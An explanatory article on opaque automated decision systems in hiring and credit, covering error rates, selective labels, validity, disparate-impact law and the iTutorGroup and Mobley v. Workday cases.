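# Opaque automated systems in hiring, housing, credit, trading and other high-stakes decisions: reliability, accountability and human review

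## What opaque, reliable and accountable mean for a decision system

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking, recommendation or verdict makes or shapes a decision about a person or a transaction. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, landlords to screen tenants, lenders to grant or refuse credit, benefit agencies to look for fraud, courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, and trading firms to place orders. The developer builds or sells the software, and the deployer, such as an employer or lender, uses it to make decisions, though one organisation can do both. Many systems are opaque, meaning that the people affected by them or using them cannot find out why they gave a particular output.

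iTutorGroup, an e-learning company, used to hire thousands of tutors a year in the United States to teach online from home. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, sued it. According to the complaint, as the trade publication HR Dive summarised it, one applicant entered her real birth date and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she applied again with identical details and a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had set its platform to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in all. The company denied this and settled for $365,000. The consent decree of September 2023, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises, forbids it to ask for a birth date before it makes a job offer.

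Anyone in that applicant's place would want to know whether the rejection was right, why it happened, and who answers for it. Her two applications differed only in the birth date, which largely explained why she was rejected. The company answered for it by paying money, without admitting anything. Nobody had to establish whether she would have taught well, because the alleged rule was unlawful either way. In most disputes over software, whether the decision was right matters a great deal, and asking that question properly takes some arithmetic.

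### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or agency withholds its method to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when they are given it. The third is the complexity of learned models. A program that has fitted many thousands of numerical weights to past data may contain no rule that a person could state, and its own engineers may be unable to give the applicant a meaningful reason for a particular output.

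Different sources of opacity need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's or a claimant's lack of training. Neither helps much with complexity, where the choice is between a simpler model and methods for explaining a score after the fact, which have their own problems. A system can also be opaque for more than one of these reasons, as when a vendor keeps secret a model that it could not explain anyway.

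A decision system can be opaque without being complex, as the iTutorGroup case shows. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the press had widely reported it as a case about artificial intelligence, while the complaint alleged only that the application form asked for a birth date and that the software rejected people above an age cut-off. The rule was simple, but it was as opaque to applicants as a neural network because nobody had told them about it.

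Opacity is also separate from error. A model that nobody understands can predict well even where a published points table is worthless. An outsider can test an opaque system by changing one input and watching the output, as happened with the tutor's second application. Measuring how often the system is wrong also requires data on actual outcomes.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them would succeed in it. A tool shortlists 250 people, of whom 100 would succeed. The shortlist therefore includes 150 people who would not succeed, and the 750 people left out include 100 who would.

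| | Would succeed | Would not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Rejected | 100 | 650 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of shortlisted people who would succeed (100 of 250, or 40%). The false negative rate is the share of good applicants the tool misses (100 of 200, or 50%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants the tool shortlists (150 of 800, or 18.75%).

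The tool does better than chance. Its shortlist of 250 includes 100 good applicants, whereas a random draw of 250 would include about 50. But its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are correct, is 75% (the 100 good applicants it shortlisted plus the 650 unsuitable ones it rejected). An employer who rejected everyone would score 80%. When most applicants are unsuitable, an employer can learn little from a high accuracy figure alone.

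Which error harms the person being judged depends on what counts as a "positive". In the table, a positive is a person who would succeed, so a false negative harms an applicant. In fraud detection or bail decisions, a positive is fraud or a crime, so a false positive harms an innocent person.

If the tool returns the same 250 names every time it runs on the same applications, it is perfectly repeatable, but it still misses half the good applicants, and the same half each time. If ten employers use it for similar jobs, those 100 people lose ten chances. If the ten employers instead each missed half the good applicants independently, all ten would reject a given good applicant only about once in a thousand times.

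Human assessments are much less repeatable than software's. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on 52. Software therefore has a real advantage, but only in repeatability.

A reliable system keeps to a stated error rate wherever the deployer uses it, and continues to do so over time. (Psychologists who study tests often use "reliability" to mean repeatability, which causes a lot of confusion.) Suppose a developer states that its hiring tool misses half the good applicants. If the tool does miss half of them in every branch and every season, it is reliable in this sense, though mediocre. It would be unreliable if it missed 30% in the head office and 70% in the regions, even if the average was still half.

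Many tools give a probability instead of a verdict, and these can be checked for calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs in about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance. Suppose the tool gave each shortlisted applicant a 40% chance of success and each rejected applicant 13.3%. Both figures would match the actual rates (100 of the 250 shortlisted and 100 of the 750 rejected), so the tool would be perfectly calibrated but still miss half the good applicants. A tool that gave all 1,000 people a 20% chance would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing among them. Calibration also generally conflicts with equal error rates between groups when the outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

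### The outcomes that nobody observes

The table assumes we know how all 1,000 people would have done, which no employer does. An employer who hires the 250 and waits will see 100 succeed and 150 fail, which is enough to calculate precision, but will learn nothing about the other 750. If none of them would have succeeded, the false negative rate is zero. If all of them would have, the tool missed 750 of the 850 people who would have succeeded, or 88%. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 16.7% to 100%. Most of that range is implausible, but the hiring records alone cannot narrow it.

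Outcomes exist only for people who were hired, housed, lent to or released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, used a firm's records, which had demographic data on every applicant but measures of quality only for those who got an interview. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so past detentions remove the outcomes that a risk score has to predict.

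The problem is most serious when somebody wants to replace one way of deciding with another. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind (2025) recalls encountering it as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that made very small loans. If the human loan officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right, but if the officers had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

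In the hiring example, suppose a rival tool also shortlists 250 people. Of these, 150 were on the old shortlist, and 70 of those succeeded. The employer turned away the other 100, so nobody knows how they would have done. The rival's precision could be anywhere from 28% (70 of 250) to 68% (170 of 250), against 40% for the old tool, and the records cannot show which is better. D'Amour gives the general result, from a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael and others. Let ℓ be the loss from wrongly refusing someone divided by the loss from wrongly accepting someone. The range of possible differences in loss between the two systems then has a width of (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases that the present system refuses and the new one would accept. That share is 10% here. If both errors are equally bad, the rival could make anywhere from 100 fewer mistakes than the old tool to 100 more.

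The missing outcomes of rejected applicants can be estimated from hired people with similar files if those files contain everything that guided the earlier decisions. But a manager who interviewed the applicants, or a judge who watched the defendant, saw things that no file records, and the people they turned down may differ from the people they accepted in those respects. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations in both credit scoring and pretrial release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker may have had information that the software lacked. To get a single figure, it has to assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with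 the same recorded traits, and that everyone had some real chance of being selected.

An employer could also estimate how many good applicants the tool rejects by hiring some of them at random. If it hired 50 of the 750 rejected applicants and seven succeeded, it could estimate that the tool had missed about 105 good people. The estimate would be rough and the experiment expensive, and the employer has little reason to pay for it. D'Amour observes that in lending, defaults show up in the data and mostly hurt the lender, while rejections of people who would have repaid are invisible and mostly harm the applicant.

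### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is the degree to which a score predicts or measures what the deployer uses it for, in the population on which the deployer uses it. A product can therefore be valid for one purpose or population and not for another, although vendors call products "validated" as if validity were a property of the software.

American employment law has long been stricter than that. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the EEOC (2024) regulations on hiring tests and similar devices, an employer can offer three types of evidence for a test. A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores correlate with job performance. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures some trait that matters for the job. The evidence must also fit how the test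 is used. Data good enough to justify a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking people by score. In the example, evidence that the shortlisted 250 do better than the rest does not show whether number 12 on the list will do better than number 30. Another provision, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), rules out promotional literature, sellers' testimonials and usage figures as substitutes for evidence.

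The best figures on whether models stay valid in new settings come from medicine, where the outcome is often recorded for every patient. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model that works in one place may fail in another because populations differ, measurements differ, and both change over time. They cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models on new data. The test used the c-statistic, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The median fell from 0.76 in the data used to build the models to 0.64 in the new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

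A test score can also mislead about what a model has learned. A deep learning model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays scored 0.78 on its test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched on traits such as age, sex and weight, it scored 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the score fell to 0.52. The model had relied on differences in how the hospitals handled patients and very little on the bones. The original test could not have revealed this because its images came from the same hospitals as the training data.

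A decision system can also become less reliable over time, even when its formula stays the same. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers tracked its predictions over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The formula remained repeatable and still ranked patients well by risk, with a c-statistic between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, but its predicted mortality had risen to nearly three times the actual rate. Anyone using it only for ranking would have noticed nothing wrong, while a surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away more and more patients unnecessarily.

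Hiring scores may hold up better or worse in new settings than these medical models. Evidence from one setting can sometimes apply to another. The Uniform Guidelines let employers share a validity study unless something in one employer's situation is likely to change the result. Van Calster and colleagues would find good results from dozens of varied sites reassuring, though no guarantee for the next one. They advise testing the model locally before using it, then continuing to monitor and update it. A study of a coding test among graduates at one bank is evidence about graduates applying for coding jobs at that bank. Extending it to other jobs and applicants requires either new data or an argument that the differences do not matter, and whoever wants to use the score should supply one.

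### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A score can be valid on average and still shut out one group far more than another. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination claim. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected trait, as the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup did. In disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where the company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately screened out Black workers, and neither had much to do with the jobs.

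Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination, in 1991. A case now has three steps, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

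The usual first measurement is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and the shortlist of 250 contains 180 people from A and 70 from B. The rates are 30% and 17.5%, so the ratio is 17.5/30, or 0.58. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. If each group has ten applicants and the employer picks five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.6, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.8. If each group has 100,000 applicants and the rates are 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, but chance could not plausibly explain a gap of 5,000 people. The guidelines allow for both situations. The ratio also doesn't measure who would have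 done the job well, so the next legal question is validity.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits, and cited New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. On this view, a disparity matters only as a clue to hidden intent, and aptitude tests and similar tests are presumed to be job-related. The disagreement is about whether an unjustified barrier is a wrong in itself or only evidence of one. The answer matters a great deal for opaque software, because a learned model has no intentions, its deployer may not know how it weighs its inputs, and an applicant who cannot see inside it will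 struggle to name an alternative that works equally well.

The opinion does not bind any court. The EEOC sent a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines for White House review on 16 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), but no rule had been published by early December. Title VII remains in force, private plaintiffs can still sue under it, and New Jersey and Illinois have adopted their own rules that cover hiring software. Disparity calculations may still matter even if the guidelines are rescinded. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that a large disparity an employer cannot explain also serves as circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination.

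### Accountability, and what the human does

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good in an institution. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. Consequences can include fines or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when a parliament acts on an ombudsman's report. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens includes them because without them the actor is only providing information.

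He was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition fits a private employer reasonably well. Publishing a model's code, or an audit of it, does not amount to accountability under this definition. Publication gives a forum information it can use, but no particular body has to read the material, ask about it or act on it. The actor must be a firm or an official, because software can have no duty to justify itself and cannot face consequences. When both a developer and a deployer are involved, it may be far from obvious which of them is the actor. The iTutorGroup case met the definition, because the company had to respond to a federal agency in a federal court, and it paid.

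Deployers often respond to these concerns by saying that a human is involved, but that can mean three different jobs. The person may make the decision, in which case she reads the file, treats the score as one input among several, and can override it in either direction. She may instead approve outputs that the software has already produced, or hear appeals from people who object to the result.

It is hard to test whether a person decides better with software than without it, because nobody can rerun a human decision. In D'Amour's example, once the loan officer has decided with the software's help, no one can observe what she would have done without it. Ben-Michael and others propose giving the software's advice in some cases, chosen at random, and withholding it in the rest. Suppose managers without the advice hire 100 good people from 1,000 applicants, and managers with it hire 120 from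 another 1,000. Random assignment makes the two pools alike on average, so each should contain about the same number of good people. The assisted managers therefore missed about 20 fewer, even though nobody knows how many good people were rejected. The method assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision itself, and not on how anyone reached it or on what happened to other applicants.

The person who approves has less control than the title suggests. She can remove some of the 150 people on the shortlist of 250 who would fail, but she cannot rescue any of the 100 good applicants among the other 750, because she never sees their files. She is also the most exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, because she can agree with one click but needs a reason to disagree.

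Someone who hears appeals can help only the rejected applicants who come forward, and those applicants need some grounds for objecting. The tutor in the EEOC's complaint had a second application to compare with the first, but most people have only the rejection.

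## Hiring software in court: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley lost an IT job around 2017 and, by his account, then applied for more than 100 positions at companies that take applications through Workday, which sells personnel software. All of them turned him down. He is Black and over 40, has anxiety and depression, and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning. He later told the Wall Street Journal that this email made him think he was dealing with a bot, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

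Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). On 21 February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in federal court in San Francisco. This was unusual because discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not the one hiring. But applicants who suspect hiring software can rarely tell which employers use it, and suing a hundred employers separately is impractical.

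Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 and gave Mobley a month to rewrite it. She found that his own repeated rejections could not show that a specific practice had caused a broad disparity. She also found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). The parties are still arguing about that question nearly three years later.

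### When a software vendor is an employer's agent

Mobley's second complaint argued on several grounds that Workday was responsible. One was that Workday was an employment agency, which federal law regulates directly. According to Midpage's summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin rejected this argument in July 2024 because an employment agency has to procure workers for employers, and Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday did.

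She instead accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated hiring functions to it by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others. Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her as writing that employers cannot escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring to a third party. The EEOC had argued for this outcome in an April 2024 brief. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* quotes its position that a vendor becomes an agent when an employer gives it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf, which may include relying on the results of a selection procedure that the vendor runs.

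Lin was worried about a gap in the law. Before the hearing, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she had asked both sides who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know about the screening would have had no intent to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The gap is narrower than the example suggests, because a rejected graduate could still sue an employer for disparate impact, which does not require intent. But the graduate would first have to find out that the employer used the tool, and would then be suing an employer unaware of the screening instead of the vendor responsible for it.

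The ruling does not cover makers of spreadsheets and email programs. Lin accepted that they are not agents, as Seyfarth notes, because employers delegate no responsibility to them. In an example she gave later, an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off. The employer chose the criterion and the spreadsheet only applied it. By that test, a company that had only supplied iTutorGroup's application form would not have been an agent, since the EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup set the age limits itself. Liability therefore depends heavily on who supplied the criterion. This is hard to determine for a machine-learning model, because customers choose the settings and the training data may describe their own staff.

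Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool might have unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists what persuaded her: the number of rejections, their timing, and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. Mobley once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

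A hundred rejections prove more when each application had a good chance of succeeding. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million offers, so an average application had roughly a 7.6% chance. An applicant with that chance every time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. With a 2% chance every time, the probability would be about 13%. Whether the rejections are striking therefore depends on whether Mobley was a good candidate for most of the jobs, as he says he was.

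### Three features, and who got a score

The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or marks it "pending" or "unable to score". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits an opening, but it uses more information. According to a joint letter to the court quoted by PPC Land, this includes the job title and description, the job's and candidate's locations, years of experience, and education level and major. Fetch searches people the employer already has on file, including its own staff and earlier unsuccessful applicants, and suggests some of them for other openings. People it doesn't suggest have no way of knowing that it ran.

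Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued. Each customer decides whether to turn a feature on. Workday says most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama. A person can therefore apply through a Workday page and be rejected without ever receiving a score.

That became important in May 2025, when Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action usually covers everyone who fits its definition unless they leave. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the bar at this stage is low. The only consequence of preliminary certification is that people who may qualify get a notice inviting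 them to join.

The collective consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and did not get a recommendation from its AI. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to the labels that Candidate Skills Match gives applicants. She wrote that a "low" label could amount to a denied recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation. She left open whether "fair" or "good" could too. The answer affects the statistics as well as the size of the group, since a tool might give older applicants fewer "strong" labels but no more "low" ones.

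Workday also objected that many members would be unqualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin answered that the injury is losing an equal chance to compete. An applicant who would never have got the job can still ask the court to stop an unfair selection process, though he may not be able to claim damages.

Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software over the period, and warned that notices might reach hundreds of millions of people. In July 2025 Lin widened the collective to include applicants scored by HiredScore's features, HR Dive reported. More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026, according to the news site Infobae.

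### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, challenge practices with a disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the same. HR Dive reported that Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026 and found the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants persuasive. In July she refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held an appeal at that point would not bring the case closer to its end. The collective's age claim therefore depends on a reading of the statute that two appeals courts have rejected, and it will fail if a higher court eventually agrees with them, regardless of how the software behaves.

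In March Lin also dismissed the disability claim of Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint had not explained how the software could disadvantage somebody for a physical illness. Lin gave her permission to try again. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing doubted that a screening tool could work out that an applicant had had cancer. In the next version of the complaint, the plaintiffs alleged that the tools could pick up gaps in employment, medical leave, and patterns that fit treatment and recovery. Lin let that version stand on 22 June.

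Her June ruling matters to vendors mainly because of how it applied California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she relied on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court. Under that decision, an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring, so Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable. She also held that the state's law can protect applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If higher courts agree, a California vendor could face claims under the state's law from applicants anywhere in the country.

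### What 18 standard deviations means

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers, has described their main evidence. In the motion, the plaintiffs claim that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected figure by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. They also claim that many rejections came very soon after the application, often at night or at weekends. No court has made findings on these claims.

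A standard deviation measures how far a number typically strays from its expected value by chance alone. Suppose 100,000 people from group B and 400,000 from group A apply for jobs, and employers select 10% of B and 12% of A. They select 58,000 people in total, or 11.6% of applicants. If group membership made no difference, the expected number selected from B would be 11,600, with a standard deviation of about 91. The actual number is 10,000, which is 1,600 lower, or about 17.7 standard deviations. Courts have often treated a gap of two or three standard deviations as enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and a gap of 17.7 rules it out.

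Yet B's selection rate is 0.83 of A's, which passes the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants from B and 4,000 from A, the same rates would differ by only 1.8 standard deviations, because that figure grows with the square root of the number of applicants. A small employer that selects five of 100 applicants from B and 12 of 100 from A also has a difference of 1.8 standard deviations, although its ratio is 0.42, far below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

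The number of standard deviations therefore shows how confidently we can rule out chance, but it is a poor guide to the size of the gap. With 50 million applicants in the same proportions, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points would produce 18 standard deviations. Duane Morris's account of the motion gives no selection rates, so we can't tell from it whether the gap is trivial or huge. Even a modest gap can matter at this scale, since group B loses 1,600 places in the earlier example.

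Ruling out chance does not identify the cause either. Suppose the applicants in the example were split between two employers, one that selects 5% of applicants from each group and one that selects 15%. If half of group B but only 30% of group A applied to the more selective employer, the overall rates would again be 10% and 12%, and the gap would again be 17.7 standard deviations, although neither employer treated the groups differently. An expert can avoid this problem by comparing people who applied for the same opening. Workday complains that the plaintiffs lump together different products and hiring situations, which is a strong objection to any analysis that does not make that comparison.

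### Workday's replies

Workday filed two briefs on 10 November, one opposing the class and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. Workday mainly argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It says there is no evidence that its features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these arguments.

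The missing ages look like a serious weakness because the age collective is the only group Lin has certified so far. She suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years as a proxy for age when working out whom to notify. An expert could try the same approach, with some loss of accuracy.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is some evidence for Workday, since applicants might be expected to do worse where a harmful feature was enabled, but it is weak because most applications fail at both groups of employers. If a tool cut older applicants' chances by a third, from 6% to 4%, their failure rate would rise only from 94% to 96%, which applicants' own accounts would hardly reveal. The declarations also all come from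 people who say the tools harmed them, so they allow no comparison with other applicants.

### Tracing a rejection back to a score

A score can have kept someone from getting an interview only if a scoring feature was on for that opening, it scored the application badly, and a recruiter or an automatic rule acted on the result. Applicants see only the rejection, if they are told at all. The employer can find out what its recruiters did but may not know how the model weighs location or years of experience. Workday knows how the model works and can see which customers have enabled its features, but it told the court that its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data except under a court order. So neither Mobley nor Workday can show from their own records whether a score made the difference.

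A rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after the application, is good evidence that no human read the application, but much weaker evidence that Workday's AI was responsible. The employer could also have set a simple rule, such as requiring a licence, and rejected everyone who failed it. Under Lin's spreadsheet example, Workday would not be liable for that. Hughes says some employers told her she lacked a minimum requirement that she met, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. A badly worded question on a form would explain that at least as well as a biased model.

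Workday's main assurance is that its tools look only at job qualifications and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. This does not settle the matter either, because a disparate-impact claim does not require that the software have any information about race. Bussing also points out that an address, a school and a work history are enough for a good guess at many such traits, and the plaintiffs argue that "Morehouse College" on Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race.

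Several kinds of record would go most of the way towards an answer:

- settings logs that show which features each employer had on for each opening, and when;
- the score or label for each application, with the time and the version of the model;
- activity logs that show whether a recruiter opened the application, whether she sorted or filtered by score, and whether a person or a rule issued the rejection;
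- applicants' qualifications, race, sex, disability status, and age or graduation year;
- Workday's own tests for bias.

An expert could use these to compare the labels of similarly qualified people who applied for the same opening and see whether the software put one group at a disadvantage. The expert would then have to check whether the labels changed anyone's decision, for example by comparing selection rates before and after employers switched a feature on. If older applicants' selection rate fell from 90% of younger applicants' to 75% after the switch, while the ratio stayed level at employers that never used the feature, the feature would be the likely cause. If the ratio did not change at any of the employers, recruiters were probably ignoring the labels.

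A court can order companies to hand over many of these records, but someone has to request them. In January 2026, Lin rebuked the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Workday had given them its customer list three months earlier, but they had not subpoenaed a single employer, even though they had repeatedly called evidence from employers central. They appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. They also said they were still waiting for Workday's bias audits, but they had not followed through on an earlier attempt to get bias-testing data by court order.

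### Who enforces the law now

The EEOC could have subpoenaed those records itself, but it is now unlikely to take up a case like this. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement based on disparate impact. The order changes less for hiring software than it might seem, because even before it the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes. But applicants have lost the prospect of such cases and of further help like the 2024 brief.

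Private suits continue because an executive order cannot amend the statutes that allow them. Lin certified the age collective about three weeks after the order. But private plaintiffs must fund experts and evidence. Mobley and the others argued in seeking class status that the expense and complexity of the case would make individual suits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

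States are writing their own rules on who is responsible. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. On that reading, a Connecticut employer could not defend itself by blaming its vendor's software. The employer would remain responsible, but the rule would not decide whether the developer is responsible too. Colorado addresses that question with rules on shared fault and indemnity, and a tenant-scoring company faced it in the SafeRent case.

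Lin will hear the motions on the class and the collective on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the tools discriminate. Infobae reports that if she breaks up the age collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the 15,000 claims but leave each person free to sue alone. Few are likely to do so, because each would need much the same logs and experts as the group to argue over a handful of lost job applications.

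## Do hiring tests and AI interviewers predict job success better than managers?

The court in the Workday case has not yet had to consider whether applicants the software labels "strong" do better work than those it labels "low", which is the main question for an employer deciding whether to use such labels. Psychologists have compared tests, formulas and human judgement since the 1950s, and economists have more recently followed hundreds of thousands of real applicants.

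### How to validate a hiring tool

The cleanest way to check whether a hiring test predicts performance is for an employer to score every applicant, hire without looking at the scores, and wait until the new staff have a performance record. The employer then calculates the correlation, r, between the scores and performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. If r is 0, the scores do not help to predict performance, and if r is 1, they predict it perfectly. Because waiting for new staff to build a record takes so long, many researchers instead test a firm's current staff and compare the scores with their existing ratings.

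A correlation is easier to picture as a probability. Assume that scores and performance together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The chance that someone in the top half by score is also in the top half by performance is then

P = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. An r of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. An r of 0.28 gives 59%, and an r of 0.44 gives 64.5%. Real ratings often bunch near the top of the scale, so these figures are approximate. The formula doesn't apply to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone stayed for a month.

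Employers see performance only for the people they hired, which usually makes r too low because those people have more similar scores than applicants overall. If r is 0.40 among all applicants, it will be only about 0.25 among those hired when the employer takes the top half by score, and about 0.18 when it takes the top tenth. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the spread of scores shrank.

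Errors in supervisors' ratings lower r further. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generally assumes a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings and divides r by the square root of 0.60, about 0.77. For tests of job knowledge, this raises the average correlation from 0.31 to 0.40.

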